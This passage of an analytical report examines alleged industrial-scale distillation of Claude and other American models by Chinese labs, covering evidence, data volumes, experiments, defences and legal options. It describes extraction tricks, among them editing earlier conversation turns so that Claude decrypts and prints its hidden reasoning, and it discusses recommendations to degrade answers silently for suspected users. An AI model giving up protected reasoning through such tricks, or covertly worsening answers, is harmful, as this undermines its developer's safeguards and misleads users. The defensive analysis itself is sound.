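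OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models automatically and hid behind third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

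### Alibaba and the September accusations

The largest known case came later. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. The total was nine times that of the three February campaigns combined. Alibaba allegedly used just over 3,500 accounts, averaging about 43,000 exchanges each, compared with roughly 690 in the February cases. Anthropic had announced new detection tools in February, but they evidently didn't prevent a much bigger campaign from starting within a few months.

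ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the labs' methods included feeding Claude their users' conversations with the labs' own models, buying transcripts from resellers, and secretly passing their customers' requests on to Claude. Rerouted requests would be hard to recognize because they come from real people with ordinary questions.

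In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' AI development.

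The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither had been released by then. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had already released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It released updated versions of both during 2025, which may explain some of the list but not the mid-2025 date.

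The agencies also allege that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before Moonshot presented Kimi K3. If Moonshot had no earlier access, it had enough time to collect data for a final round of training, but it must have done most of the work on such a large model before Fable 5 went on sale.

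### Replies and the quality of the evidence

Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-generated text.

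Nearly all of this evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it used the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. It didn't publish the request data, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. The three US agencies may have their own intelligence, but they haven't released any. The Chinese companies and their government have just as much reason to play the practice down.

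The most telling evidence is the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which an unnamed source in The Business Times attributed to safeguards against distillation. Those safeguards could delay the model only if Z.AI had been counting on distilled data. The claim rests on that one source, but the source has less obvious reason than Anthropic to exaggerate.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges, while developers usually measure training data in tokens. The table converts exchanges to tokens by assuming that Claude wrote either 2,000 tokens per exchange, which would fit a detailed answer, or 10,000, which would fit a long piece of reasoning or code. It compares the results with the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of general text.

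| Campaign | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange | Share of V3's pretraining text | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Share of V3's pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.3 billion | 0.002% | 1.5 billion | 0.01% |
| All three February campaigns | 32 billion | 0.2% | 160 billion | 1.1% |
| Alibaba | 302 billion | 2% | 1.5 trillion | 10% |

Claude's answers therefore couldn't replace pretraining for any of these companies, although the answers Alibaba collected would be a noticeable addition to the pretraining data. The collections are much larger relative to the data used in later stages, when a developer turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for one of the last stages of training R1. The February campaigns collected 20 times as many exchanges, and Alibaba collected nearly 190 times as many.

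The answers were also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's mid-range model in 2025, the February campaigns would have cost about $480,000 under the lower assumption and Alibaba's about $4.5 million. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $4,500, and a hundred times as many would have cost $450,000, which is still small next to its published training cost of $5.6 million. The three US agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data, but the larger omission is the money an American company spent building the teacher model.

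### What experiments have measured

Researchers who tried distillation in 2023 found that student models copied ChatGPT's style but gained few of its abilities. Experiments with newer reasoning models have gone much better.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek directly compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It gave one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a long course of reinforcement learning and trained another on the 800,000 examples it had made with R1's help. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had one of Google's Gemini models answer just 1,000 questions and trained a similar Qwen model on the worked solutions.

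Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers the stronger form of distillation. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a larger Qwen model's probabilities and compared this with training the same small model through reinforcement learning. In 2026, Anthropic measured how much a teacher's reasoning helps the student. Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

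The first three experiments in the table used the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 problems. Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Experiment | Score in the comparison case | Score after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | 47.0% (reinforcement learning alone) | 72.6% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 26.7% (before training) | 50.0% |
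| Alibaba, 8 billion parameters | 67.6% (reinforcement learning) | 74.4% |
| Anthropic | 71.8% (summarized reasoning) | 80.4% (full reasoning) |

Training on a thousand examples raised one model's score from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. The model had probably already learned the mathematics in pretraining, since so few examples can't have taught it much, and learned from them to work through a problem at length. If so, distillation works this well only for a developer that already has a strong base model, and building one takes a lot of compute.

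Alibaba's experiment is the clearest evidence that distillation can save compute. Distillation took 1,800 chip-hours, about a tenth of the 17,920 that reinforcement learning took, and produced a better model. But Alibaba owned both models and could read the teacher's probabilities, which a company distilling Claude through an API can't do.

In Anthropic's test, the student model solved 43 more problems out of 500 when trained on the full reasoning than when trained without it, which shows why distillers want it. To measure how much the student gained from distillation overall, we would also need its score before training.

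A stronger model is not always a better teacher for distillation. The OpenThoughts project found in 2025 that models trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B performed better than models trained on answers from R1, although R1 was the stronger model on some of the same kinds of problem.

All of these experiments used tasks with answers that a computer can check. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's students were also much smaller than their teachers. Nobody has published a controlled test in which a company trains a flagship model twice, once with a rival's answers and once without. We would need that comparison to say how much distillation has narrowed the gap between China and the United States.

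### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic argues that the rapid advances of these labs "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that observers who credit Chinese ingenuity wrongly conclude that export controls have failed. The House Select Committee on the CCP goes further, believing that China couldn't have a competitive AI industry without American models' abilities, imported chipmaking equipment and memory, and American chips in third countries. Because the committee lists these together, we can't tell from its claim how much distillation contributes by itself.

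Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more skeptical. It calls the volume of data a "pretty crude way to measure impact" and says that adding Claude's outputs to another company's training process is itself a research problem. Researchers have seen many cases of a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly making the student worse. On this view, a Chinese lab that distills successfully must already be good at training models.

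DeepSeek's R1-Zero is strong evidence for the skeptics. DeepSeek trained this experimental model from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent, so DeepSeek could produce most of R1's mathematical ability without a teacher's reasoning to copy. The company published the method, and others have since used similar ones.

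Distillation doesn't replace chips either. Anthropic itself points out that a company needs advanced chips to distill on a large scale. The student still needs pretraining, and if its developer adds reinforcement learning, it also has to generate its own attempts and learn from them. A teacher can reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning by supplying tasks and grades. This matters more now than it did for R1, because developers use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

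A student that only imitates also can't learn abilities its teacher lacks. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind the best American ones at about seven months since 2023. One would expect roughly that lag from companies that copy each American release, but a shortage of compute could also cause it.

Distillation probably saves Chinese developers months of work on each model, particularly on reasoning and coding agents, but it probably accounts for less of their progress than the three US agencies suggest. Its effect may become clearer in 2027. If distillation really is the core of Chinese AI development, the new safeguards should leave Chinese models further behind. However, the November rule on rented compute will slow the same companies at the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens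 Access to Chips* describes the companies as under pressure from both directions.

Distillation can also reduce an API supplier's leverage. The hypothetical lab from earlier, with saved outputs worth 10 on an index of 100, lost 23.2 months' worth of supply over two years. If it could distill those outputs into a model worth 50, it would still lose 19.9 months' worth, because the model would age as newer ones appeared. The loss would shrink proportionally more for a lab that already had a reasonable substitute. If distillation improved that lab's domestic model from 80 to 90 percent of the quality of continued supply, its loss from a cut-off would fall from 4.8 months' worth to 2.4, so a supplier that failed to stop distillation could lose half its leverage over the lab.

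### Defenses and what they cost honest users

Anthropic's main defense is to encrypt Claude's reasoning before the API returns it. The customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next request so that Claude can continue where it left off. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains.

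Anthropic's API now returns an error if anyone has changed the messages, tools or instructions that came before a piece of reasoning. This check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, where Anthropic sees the most distillation. Most of Anthropic's newest models also don't read reasoning that belongs to an unrelated account, so distillers can't easily carry it over to a new account after a ban.

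Honest developers also edit conversations. They shorten old messages to save money, insert reminders, or change an agent's tools partway through a job. Some must now rewrite their software. Until then, they can have the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may have to repeat it, and the customer pays for the extra tokens. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for any customer to see why a model gave a wrong answer.

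Anthropic also screens requests for attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier thoughts into another language. 许 reports that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. Even that low rate can affect many honest users because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests come from distillers and the classifier catches 900 of them. If it also flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,000, it would block about 1,000 honest requests, slightly more than half of everything it stops. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate. The charge discourages distillers from trying repeatedly, but some honest customers also pay for blocked requests.

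Traffic patterns can reveal distillation that isn't apparent from a single request. The security agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate, though a fast-growing start-up can look much the same. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often posed as them to open accounts. These groups probably have less paperwork than a large company, so the checks are likely to delay them more.

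A supplier can also alter the answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks its next token. It uses a stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would help the student learn, then makes the teacher favor tokens that help less. The teacher's reasoning still leads to good answers, but a student learns much less from it. A stronger change also makes the teacher's own answers worse, so the supplier has to decide how strong to make it.

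The agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. This is worse than a refusal for an honest user suspected by mistake, who gets a poorer answer without knowing it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects to Anthropic silently withholding Fable's abilities from people it suspects of developing frontier models. When Anthropic suspects distillation, by contrast, it switches the user to an older model and tells them. The agencies also found that Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so secret changes may not fool distillers for long.

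Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so if distillers learned to avoid detection, the methods would appear to have worked. Even a real reduction of that size might leave distillers with a lot of data. If Alibaba's campaign shrank by the same proportion, it would still collect between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges, and a lab can noticeably improve a model's reasoning with a thousand good examples.

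Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, giving up what it calls meaningful revenue. Other suppliers have the same financial reason to accept this traffic, and a distiller that Anthropic turns away can go to one of them. Anthropic published its methods partly to persuade these suppliers to act too.

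### The legal and government response

AI suppliers have no simple case against distillation under American law. A distiller breaks the supplier's terms of service, but a contract claim is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that used false names. Trade secret law is hard to apply because, as LawAI points out, it protects information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. The supplier's strongest argument is that thousands of coordinated accounts let a distiller learn more than a normal customer could.

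LawAI thinks the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete, nonpublic reasoning. Anthropic has described customers tricking Claude into printing encrypted reasoning, which sounds much closer to that. Hiding the reasoning may therefore give developers a better legal claim as well as a technical defense. Prosecutors could also consider charging the distillers with unauthorized computer access for using false credentials, though it would still be hard to arrest anyone in China.

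The House Select Committee wants BIS and the Justice Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage, but acknowledges that existing law doesn't always cover the newer practices the committee describes. An article in Just Security argues for using national security powers instead. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then ban American cloud companies from providing them with compute for training, and finally freeze their assets if the extraction continued. At each step, it would state what the three companies had to do to have the measures lifted.

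BIS could take the first step easily, because it needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The main obstacle seems to be political. By June 2026, a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

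The September advisory only makes recommendations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government hadn't put any company on the Entity List over distillation or announced a comprehensive policy on it. Washington blacklisted an Alibaba-linked company in November, but *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) attributes that to suspected chip diversion. So far, the known penalties for distillation have come from American developers, which close accounts and refuse service.

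The Entity List probably wouldn't deter much distillation. BIS put Z.AI on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, but the security agencies allege that the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A listing restricts exports to a company but doesn't stop it from buying answers through a reseller. A listing would also take little away from Chinese companies, because they already need licenses for the best American chips and Beijing blocks most of the chips that Washington approves.

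A ban on cloud services would hurt less now than when Just Security proposed it, because the November rule already restricts large rentals abroad. The government could still offer to approve some of those rentals for labs that stop distilling, but it would have to verify that they had stopped, which is difficult when labs work through other people's accounts.
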